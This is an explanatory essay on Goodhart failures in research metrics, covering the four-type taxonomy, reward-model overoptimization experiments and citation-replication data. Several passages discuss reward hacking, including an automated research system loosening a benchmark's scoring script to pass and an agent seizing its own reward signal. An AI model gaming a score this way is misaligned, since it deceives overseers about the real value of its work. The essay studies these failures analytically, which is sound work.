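# Four kinds of Goodhart failure in measures of research value

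## The four Goodhart effects and how to tell them apart

A proxy for research value is a measurable stand-in for whether a piece of research is true, important and useful to later work, which nobody can observe directly. Four proxies are in common use. Citation counts should indicate how far later researchers relied on a paper. A gain on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, should indicate that a new method does a task better than older methods. Reviewer scores should indicate what informed colleagues think of a paper's soundness and importance. A successful replication, in which researchers test the same claim on new data, should indicate that the claim is true. Universities, journals and funders have long applied such measures to people. Developers now also apply them to automated research systems, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments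 and report results with little human direction.

Any of these proxies can fail once someone tries to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He gave no reason there for the collapse. In the December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed that at least four mechanisms lie behind it. David Manheim, who studies metrics in public policy, then helped turn the post into a paper, which Garrabrant announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

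*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls whoever uses the measure the regulator. In research, this might be a funder, a journal, a university or the developer of an automated system. The regulator has a goal G that it cannot observe, so it keeps every candidate whose score on a metric M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks the statistical relationship between G and M. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to add optimization pressure. It is pure selection, because the regulator chooses among existing candidates without changing them. Intervention means acting on a candidate, or on the measuring process, so that the score changes. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, causal failures need an intervention, and adversarial failures need a second party with its own goal.

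Manheim and Garrabrant draw their examples from wind speeds, schools and snakes. No published study appears to have sorted the failures of research measures by type, so assigning a type to a research case is an interpretation that needs a test to support it.

### Regressional Goodhart

Selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal, and the noise is normally distributed random error. If a foundation funds the proposal with the highest reviewer score out of a hundred, that proposal is probably good, and its reviewers were probably generous too.

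The size of the disappointment follows from a short calculation. Let value G have mean 0 and variance 1, let the noise N be independent of G with mean 0 and variance s², and let both be normal. The covariance of value and score is then Cov(G, M) = Var(G) = 1, and the variance of the score is 1 + s². Now split value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, G = bM + R. The choice b = Cov(G, M)/Var(M) = 1/(1 + s²) leaves a remainder that has no correlation with M. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score, and

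$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1 + s^2}$$

With s² = 1, the noise varies as much as the value does. A paper with a score of 3 then has an expected value of 1.5, and the other half of its score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version for arbitrary means and variances. The shrinkage factor there is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(N)), exactly for normal noise and approximately for noise within narrow bounds. (A reward model is a model trained to predict a judgement, whose output then serves as a training score for another model.)

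Under this formula, a paper that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and expected value always rises with the score. A funder who faces only regressional error should therefore still pick the top proposal, but expect its value to be lower than its score. Garrabrant calls the regressional effect the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid.

Correcting for the noise can also change which proposal is chosen. A proposal that scores 3 from an erratic panel with s² = 2 has an expected value of 1, while a proposal that scores 2 from a careful panel with s² = 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an extreme case in *Embedded Agency*, where a quantity has variance 1 and the observer sees it with 10 added or subtracted at random. A reading of 9.3 almost certainly means the true value is −0.7, so a Bayesian estimate removes nearly all the noise. They add that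 the estimate can be trusted only if the assumed distribution resembles the real one.

### Extremal Goodhart

Candidates with extreme proxy values may come from conditions quite unlike those in which people saw the proxy track the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example. Suppose a proxy and a goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. Someone who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will tend to get a good goal value too. With enough draws, though, the chosen point will be near the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest, and the goal value there is only average. The correlation still holds among ordinary points, but at the extreme the circle's boundary determines which point is chosen.

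Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In model insufficiency, the regulator relies on a simplified relationship that approximately holds in the familiar range, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. For example, an automated scorer fitted to ordinary submissions might learn that papers with more ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method at a time) are better. That may be true between two and ten ablations, but a search for the highest score will favor a paper with sixty, where the relationship may no longer hold.

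In a change of regime, the relationship between the measure M and the goal G changes once M passes some point a. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" models this as G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y above it. It gives the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the range the instrument can handle. Benchmarks can have a similar threshold. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a system that gets every problem right scores 95%, and any system above 95% must have reproduced some of the errors.

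### Causal Goodhart

A proxy can correlate with a goal even when changing the proxy would not change the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, and Demski and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with a person who carries one to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene.

The regulator can act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose that statistical training raises both reviewer scores and replication success, and a university puts all its researchers through the same course. Both outcomes improve, but because everyone now has the training, the remaining differences in reviewer scores come from other things, and a high score predicts replication less well than it used to. Further pressure on the scores then does less to improve replication, though Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the overall result need not be worse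 than before.

An intervention on an intermediary changes a variable that links the goal to the metric. Valuable papers attract attention, and attention brings citations. If a press office decides how much attention each paper gets, citations go up without any change in value, and the count no longer carries information about value.

In metric manipulation, someone sets the number directly. For example, a laboratory that rewrites a scoring script to make its own method pass changes only M.

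Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, because most AI did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on coding agents, gives an example. Unit tests correlate with correct code because careful developers write both. A language model can write passing tests without that care, so the code may still be incorrect.

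A regulator that only selects can also misjudge the causal structure without producing causal failure. For example, citation counts depend on field size as well as value. A dean who ignores this when hiring by citation count will hire too many people from large fields, but won't change anyone's count. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such mistakes as worsened regressional error when the ignored cause behaves like ordinary noise, and as extremal error when it does not.

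### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's knows that the regulator uses the proxy and exploits this to pursue its own goal. For example, authors may agree to cite one another because a promotion committee counts citations. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type by whether the agent already had its own goal or acquired it because of the regulator's incentive.

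They name the case without incentives after Campbell's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In their model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is error, and the agent selects candidates using M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's own goal.

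For example, an author with a favourite theory can get reviewers to select papers that support it. Let G_A be how much a paper helps the theory, and let X be its surface appeal, which averages zero and raises reviewer scores without adding value. The author submits only papers with a high product G_A · X, which either help the theory and have appeal or hurt the theory and lack appeal. The reviewers then reject the unappealing papers, so the published ones favour the theory.

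Manheim and Garrabrant call the case with incentives the cobra effect, after a story they treat as only supposedly historical, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes some other cause of the metric that used to stay constant. For example, if a ministry pays per published paper, authors will split one study into four. The agent can also respond by selecting, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect. An author who runs twenty analyses and submits the most striking one hasn't altered any finding, but has made the regressional error much worse.

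### A test for each type

Each definition implies something an observer could change in order to see whether the gap between proxy and value changes with it.

| Type | What to change | What happens if this type is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Measure the same candidates again with independent error | The top scores fall back towards the average |
| Extremal | Compare the ordinary range of scores with the extreme range | The proxy tracks value in the ordinary range and stops doing so beyond it |
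| Causal | Compare candidates that already had a high score with candidates that someone raised to it | The gap appears only among the raised ones |
| Adversarial | Hide the proxy from the participants, or change it without telling them | The gap shrinks |

The test for the regressional effect comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where Garrabrant recommends choosing with one proxy and estimating the value of the choice with another whose error is independent. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back test data. The formula above implies that papers with a first score of m will average m/(1 + s²) on a second score of the same kind with independent noise. The paper that scored 3 should therefore average 1.5 the second time. That is also its expected value, so the drop measures how much luck raised the first score, without anyone needing to observe the paper's true value.

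The formula is the baseline for the extremal test. Garrabrant notes that extremal effects disappear in a simple joint normal distribution while regressional effects remain. Gao and colleagues conclude that if this kind of regressional error were the only failure, value would always rise with the proxy, so a fall in value at high scores points to something else. The cause could still be an unusual kind of noise, since *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which errors with heavier tails than the goal make further selection useless or harmful.

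Garrabrant also gives a test for causal failure, which goes away when one samples a case that already has a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. For example, choosing the algorithm that does best on some test inputs doesn't change its performance on other inputs. The test is hard to apply in practice because the observer has to know how a candidate got its score. A method at the top of a leaderboard may be the best of a hundred honest attempts, or its developers may have tuned it to quirks of the scoring rule, and the leaderboard looks the same either way. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expect the two to behave alike in their experiments.

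The adversarial test relies on a point from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) that participants cannot game a metric they do not know. Random weights, or a metric chosen after everyone has acted, have a similar effect. The test is limited because participants can guess the metric, and training an AI system on a score gives it information about the proxy with every update, even if nobody describes the scorer to it. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, so a clean result under light pressure is only mild evidence.

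### Objections to the taxonomy

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional error is not Goodhart's law. The popular version of the law, a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, height is as good a measure at the top of the range as in the middle. The post would prefer to keep the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings.

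Manheim replied by pointing to the joint paper, which links the regressional type to the observation that the highest scorers on one measure are rarely the highest on another, even when the two correlate well. The paper calls this effect the most fundamental of the four because no inexact metric escapes it. The formula above gives some support to both sides. The ratio of expected value to score stays at 1/(1 + s²) however high the score, so the relationship holds, but the gap between the two, m·s²/(1 + s²), grows with the score. The commentator is probably right about what Goodhart meant, and Garrabrant says that the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind the original law. But anyone dividing the gap between proxy and value among its causes has to include luck, or its share will be attributed to other causes.

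The commentator also complained that the adversarial type is very broad, and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions refer to statistics. Manheim conceded that the joint paper had left this type less clear than the rest. He answered that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

In one of the models in Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an opponent who knows the victim's metric steers the victim towards cases where the metric is noisiest. An author who sends a weak paper to the venue with the most erratic reviewers does much the same, deliberately exploiting regressional error. The agents need not be hostile. In "accidental steering", as Manheim calls it, several agents each push a little, and their combined effect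 carries them past a threshold that none of them would have crossed alone. He cites work by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath on academics who find new ways to weaken statistical rigour. So the adversarial label identifies who caused a failure and why, and one of the other three labels can still describe how it happened.

Other writers classify Goodhart failures differently. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 post from the group Convergence Analysis, treats every Goodhart problem as a mistake about a causal diagram. Causal failure is a mistake about which variables affect which, and extremal failure is a mistake about the shape of the effect. Adversarial failure is a case in which the world has changed between learning and acting. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that shifts its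 effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers from one that makes its outputs harder to evaluate. It presents its analysis of the second case as conjecture.

Even the original four labels now vary in meaning between papers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, which is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. It is therefore not safe to reuse a label from another paper without its definition.

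### Who acts, and which type leads

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate metric manipulation with a teacher who alters grades, and they add in a footnote that this assumes the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher uses grades to find out what the class has learned and then changes them, the failure is causal. But if a school board judges teachers by their pupils' grades, a teacher who knows this and makes the same change is an agent, and the failure is adversarial, even though the grade book looks the same.

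Developers who loosen a benchmark's scoring script and then rely on the results have made a causal mistake. An automated system that loosens the script to pass, knowing that its developers will read the score, is an adversary. A system that learned the same behaviour in training without understanding the scorer is harder to classify. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) avoids the question by treating reward hacking, the pursuit of a score at the expense of what it measures, as a property of the evaluator and not of the agents. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal is an extremal case, a causal case or a fifth type.

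A proxy's leading type of failure is the one that explains most of the gap between proxy and value at the pressure actually applied. Identifying it requires knowing first who the regulator is and who raised the score. If an agent with a different goal used its knowledge of the proxy to raise the score, the gap counts as adversarial, and the mechanism should be named too. The next step is to divide the gap among the types of failure. Suppose the papers a committee picked score 3 on average, an independent second panel gives them 1.8, and their true value averages 1. Luck accounts for 1.2 of the total gap of 2, so regressional error is the leading type. Some other failure, which misled both panels, accounts for the remaining 0.8.

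A verdict of this kind holds only for the optimization pressure at which it was measured, and may change with a larger search. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They present this as a rough pattern and give no measurements for it. If it holds for research measures, automation should matter a great deal, because automated systems can try more candidates and optimize a score harder than people can.

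### Checking one proxy against another

No real committee would know the true value of 1 in that example. In practice, people check a proxy against a second proxy they trust more, such as citations against replication results, or an AI reviewer's scores against human reviewers' scores. Even Gao and colleagues, who know the true score in their experiments by construction, acknowledge a separate gap between that score and what people actually want.

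The check detects the full regressional error only if the two panels' errors are independent. The earlier paper scored 3 with s² = 1. If half of the noise variance comes from a fashion that both panels share, the second panel's score will average 2.25 instead of 1.5. The average fall is then 0.75 when the real shortfall is 1.5, so the check misses half of the regressional error.

A second proxy may also measure a different part of research value. Replication helps show whether a claim is true but has little to do with whether it was important. When a much-cited claim fails to replicate, its citation count was a misleading sign of truth, but some of those citations may come from useful work the claim provoked, including the study that refuted it.

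## Reward-model experiments in which the true score is known

Machine-learning researchers can avoid checking one imperfect proxy against another, at least for the simpler task of answering chatbot users' requests. They treat one scoring model's score as the truth and track that score while optimizing for an imitation of it. Gao and colleagues published careful measurements of this kind in 2022. Their GPT-3-family language models are long obsolete, but later experiments still follow the same design.

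### The gold model and its proxies

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the comparisons, and optimize the chatbot against the reward model. Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

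They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is pure selection. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, making answers with high proxy scores more likely. Because the researchers could compute the gold score at every stage, they could see how much it changed as the proxy score rose.

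To compare amounts of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 at n = 10 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the average gold score of the unoptimized model set to zero, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

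$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains disappear. Each proxy and each method has its own fitted values. Setting the derivative of the best-of-n curve to zero gives a peak gold score of α²/4β at d = α/2β. The proxy score rises throughout, but the gold score falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the chosen answer is on average no better than an unselected one.

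Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training labels also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked similar.

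The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

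### Assigning the terms to the four types

Gao and colleagues related their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected the β term to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the answers away from those on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length even where extra length has stopped helping.

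They expected causal Goodhart to look like the regressional kind. It could also involve length, since informative answers may be both better and longer, and a proxy that picked up on length would then favor long answers that are no more informative. They expected no adversarial effect because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Their models wrote a single answer to a prompt, whereas an automated research system that can open its own scoring script has far more room for manipulation.

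This reading implies a rule for which type leads. Let p be the slope of the proxy score. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is then

$$pd - d(\alpha - \beta d) = (p - \alpha)d + \beta d^2$$

The regressional part grows in proportion to d and the extremal part in proportion to d². Regressional error is larger until d reaches (p − α)/β, and extremal error is larger after that, which fits the order that Demski and Garrabrant suggested. The rule is only approximate because the proxy scores curve slightly, and any causal effect would be hidden in the regressional part. The fitted curve also can't rule out unusual noise as the source of the β term.

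### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Later work has found the same rise and fall in the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization in three methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, at sizes from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, so the effect does not depend on having a separate reward model.

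Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

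Their theory also implies that further optimization cannot raise the true score once the KL divergence passes roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the divergence for best-of-n is about ln n, the number of candidates should grow no faster than the feedback used to train the reward model. Using an automated system to produce a thousand times more candidates, and scoring them with the same reward model, breaks this rule.

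Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback, would add βd·log k to the final gold score and leave the α term unchanged. If they interpret the terms correctly, retraining corrects extremal error but not regressional error. Each doubling of k would add the same amount, so additional rounds would bring diminishing gains, a pattern that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes for repeated retraining.

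### The best of n candidates with normal errors

The earlier case, in which value and noise both have variance 1, shows how much damage regressional error would do by itself. The expected value of the winner is half its score. The score has variance 2, so the expected top score is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The last column shows what a perfect judge would have found among the same candidates.

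| Candidates (n) | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In every row, the winner's score is twice its true value, and the gap grows from 1.1 to 3.4. Regressional error is still mild when it acts alone, because the winner's true value never falls as n grows and is always 71% of what a perfect judge would have found. A larger search is therefore worthwhile if it takes few resources. The gains slow down, because the expected maximum grows only as about √(2 ln n). Aouad and colleagues say that their results resemble this kind of choice among normal draws with noisy comparisons.

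### Errors with heavy tails

The results in the table depend on the noise being normal. They change with heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often than normal errors do.

Suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, and some candidate scores 20. Its error is 19 if its value is 1, and 20 if its value is 0. With normal errors of variance 1, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the candidate is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, the ratio is 2.7 at any high score. If the density of the error falls as the fourth power of its size, the ratio is only 1.23, and it approaches 1 as the score rises, so an extreme score carries almost no information about value.

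El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They define the two cases by the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring candidates as selection becomes stricter. The effect is weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it turns negative.

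Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of value. With value between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, the expected value of the selected candidates eventually levels off, which is the weak case. With errors that follow a power law, expected value rises, peaks, and then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate, which is the strong case. When value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. At the top, the score becomes misleading if the error has the thicker tail and an excellent guide if value does. The latter could matter in research, where a few results may be worth far more than all the others.

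They also derive a rough limit on selectivity for power-law errors. A measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to pick less than about the top half of candidates, and at 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their corresponding formula allows selecting about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. So a high correlation among ordinary papers is a poor guide to how selectively a measure can be used unless the distribution of its errors is known.

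*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reached similar results with a different method. Both of the following results assume that errors are independent of value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently thicker tail than value has, the expected value of candidates above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's and value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

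Independent heavy-tailed error still counts as regressional under the tests in the previous section, because a second score with its own independent error would reveal it. Garrabrant's description of regressional error as the most benign type therefore holds only when the error has thin tails.

### When the error depends on value

The assumption that error is independent of value is the one most likely to fail in practice, and the worst outcomes come from dropping it. In a small example from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal and the proxy is exact except for candidates with values between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every value and has no heavy tails. Even so, as the score threshold rises, the expected value of the candidates above it goes to 0, the overall average, because extreme scores come more often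 from ordinary candidates with large errors than from exceptional candidates.

The outcome is worse still if the noisiest candidates are the bad ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that with normal errors whose spread depends on value, the top-scoring of n candidates ends up, as n grows, at whatever value has the widest errors. If that value is below average, a large enough search does worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, because its tail is thickest for the worst candidates.

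Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes if every answer is simply correct or incorrect. Say correct answers have an average score of μ_c with standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have a lower average μ_w but a wider spread σ_w. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

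$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it comes at about 270,000. These figures approximate the crossover, not the exact peak, but they show how strongly the safe amount of search depends on a small difference in spread. Wrong research results could plausibly have the wider spread, since a bug or leaked test data can produce an enormous apparent gain.

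The table collects these outcomes. The first three rows assume that value is bounded.

| Error | Value of the winner as n grows | Effect of further search |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of value | Keeps rising | Helpful |
| Exponential or Laplace, independent of value | Levels off above the average | Useless past a point |
| Power law, independent of value | Peaks, then returns to the average | Harmful past the peak |
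| Normal, widest for low-value candidates | Can end below the average | Worse than a random pick |
| Power law, thickest tail for the worst candidates | Falls without limit | Worse than a random pick |

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the labels differently. They call the failure weak when value stays below its maximum and strong when optimization drives value to its minimum. The third row of the table is therefore strong under the 2024 definitions and weak under the 2025 ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi also add a benign form, in which the correlation among top candidates vanishes but value still rises to its maximum, as it does with normal errors.

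They also show that dependence between value and error isn't always harmful. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, value keeps rising in proportion to the score, even when value and error are correlated. In their harmful example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when value is smallest, and optimization drives value to zero.

### Whether real reward models behave this way

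Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with thin tails. Thin-tailed, independent errors can't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment depended on value. Answers with large errors may have had features that the gold model scored low, which fits the extremal reading of the β term. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, in which case the decline would be an extreme form of luck.

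Gui and colleagues tested for a decline on tasks where a program, instead of a gold model, can check whether an answer is right. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation.

In a separate experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None showed a reliable decline in accuracy when given both question and answer. When given only the answer, one model's accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline mostly disappeared when the researchers restored the usual input format by putting a placeholder where the question had been. The model seems to have failed because the input was unlike its training data, which makes this the clearest extremal case among these experiments.

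### A thousandfold increase in candidates

Suppose an automated system raises the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million and the scorer stays the same. If the scorer's errors are normal and independent, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 to 3.4 and its score from 4.6 to 6.9. If they follow a power law, the winner's true value can fall back to the average.

In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, the effect of choosing from more candidates depends on where the gold score peaks. If it peaks at n = 1,000, the formula predicts that choosing from a million candidates would leave 78% of the peak gain. If it peaks at n = 10, choosing from 10,000 candidates is predicted to do worse than a random pick, by about as much as the best of ten did better. No one has checked the formula beyond 60,000 candidates, so the million-candidate prediction is a large extrapolation.

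Tests at small n can't show which case applies. Suppose a scorer is badly wrong on the top 0.01% of candidates and reliable on the rest. Picking the best of 10 candidates will hit the fault about once in a thousand tries, while picking the best of 10,000 will hit it 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that testing on a finite pool of candidates can't show that value will keep rising beyond the size of the pool. A research measure that worked for decades under human levels of effort may therefore contain a fault that only a much larger, automated search would reach.

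All of this assumes that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed source, but an automated system that learns from its scores changes the source. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are heavy-tailed, such a system can then raise its average score with little change in its behavior and no average improvement in its answers. For example, a model that produces a score of a million once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10. If the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, the KL divergence of this change is only about 0.0003, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000, so a penalty on divergence would do little to prevent it. Choosing the best of n is safer in this respect because it can only find extremes that the source already produces. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*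 (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure.

The tail results also treat the link between score and value as a fixed statistical relationship, so they don't show whether raising a paper's score by a particular route would also raise its value. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi begin to add causal structure in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They distinguish three arrangements of goal, proxy and other variables, including one in which a common cause drives both goal and proxy.

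The theory also leaves out deliberate gaming, and Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they considered no malicious or adversarial player. An agent that knows the scorer can look for an error in its favor or create one, so neither the tail of the error nor the number of candidates limits the damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to this case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective ends in catastrophe, while random behavior is safe and the right limit on capability gives valuable results. Their result concerns competence and does not require a hostile goal.

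## Citation counts in human science and the papers that fail to replicate

Nobody can compute a published paper's true score the way Gao and colleagues computed a gold score, so researchers check how well citation counts track research value by comparing them with another measure, usually expert ratings or replication results. In the natural and health sciences, citations agree moderately well with expert ratings. In psychology and economics, they seem to be only weakly related to whether a finding replicates. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, concluded that findings that fail to replicate get more citations.

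### The citation gap

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took their papers from three projects in which teams re-ran published experiments, one covering leading psychology journals, one leading economics journals, and one social-science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Their main sample is the 80 papers for which researchers had bet on the result in a prediction market before the replication took place. It has 41 papers from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 failed to replicate, meaning that the new experiment did not give a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

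By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The average paper in *Nature* or *Science* drew about 40 citations a year, and the average paper in the psychology journals drew 3 to 6. The gap was largest among the *Nature* and *Science* papers. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, an article in the magazine Horizons, reported that the failed papers had "over 150 times" the citations, which mistakes a difference of 153 for a ratio. Papers that cited a failed finding went on to receive about as many citations themselves as papers that cited a replicated one, so the extra citations did not come from obscure work.

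Bettors in prediction markets had doubted many of these papers, so specialists could tell a good deal about which findings were sound. The doubtful papers still got into top journals. The less likely bettors thought a paper was to replicate, the more citations it had, even after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy controlled for the statistical power of the original experiment. They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they say they cannot test this, and they had no data on the papers that journals rejected.

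Their explanation would work even if interest and rigor were unrelated among submissions. If an editor accepts every paper whose scores for interest and rigor add up to at least 10, a paper that scores 9 for interest needs only 1 for rigor, while a paper that scores 2 for interest needs 8. Among the accepted papers, the more interesting ones will be less rigorous on average, and if interest attracts citations, the most cited will be less rigorous too.

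### Re-analyses of the gap

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, objected to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, a method for count data that assumes the variance equals the mean. In their data, the mean is 438 citations and the variance is 504,639. However, they also used robust standard errors, which allow for excess variance, and this weakens the objection.

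The spread is still a problem for a sample this small. A variance of 504,639 means a standard deviation of about 710 citations. With 40 papers in each group, the difference between the two averages would vary by about 160 citations through chance alone, as much as the gap itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared papers within each project, which removes some of this variation, and report a p-value of 0.001. But a few papers with thousands of citations could create or hide a gap of this size.

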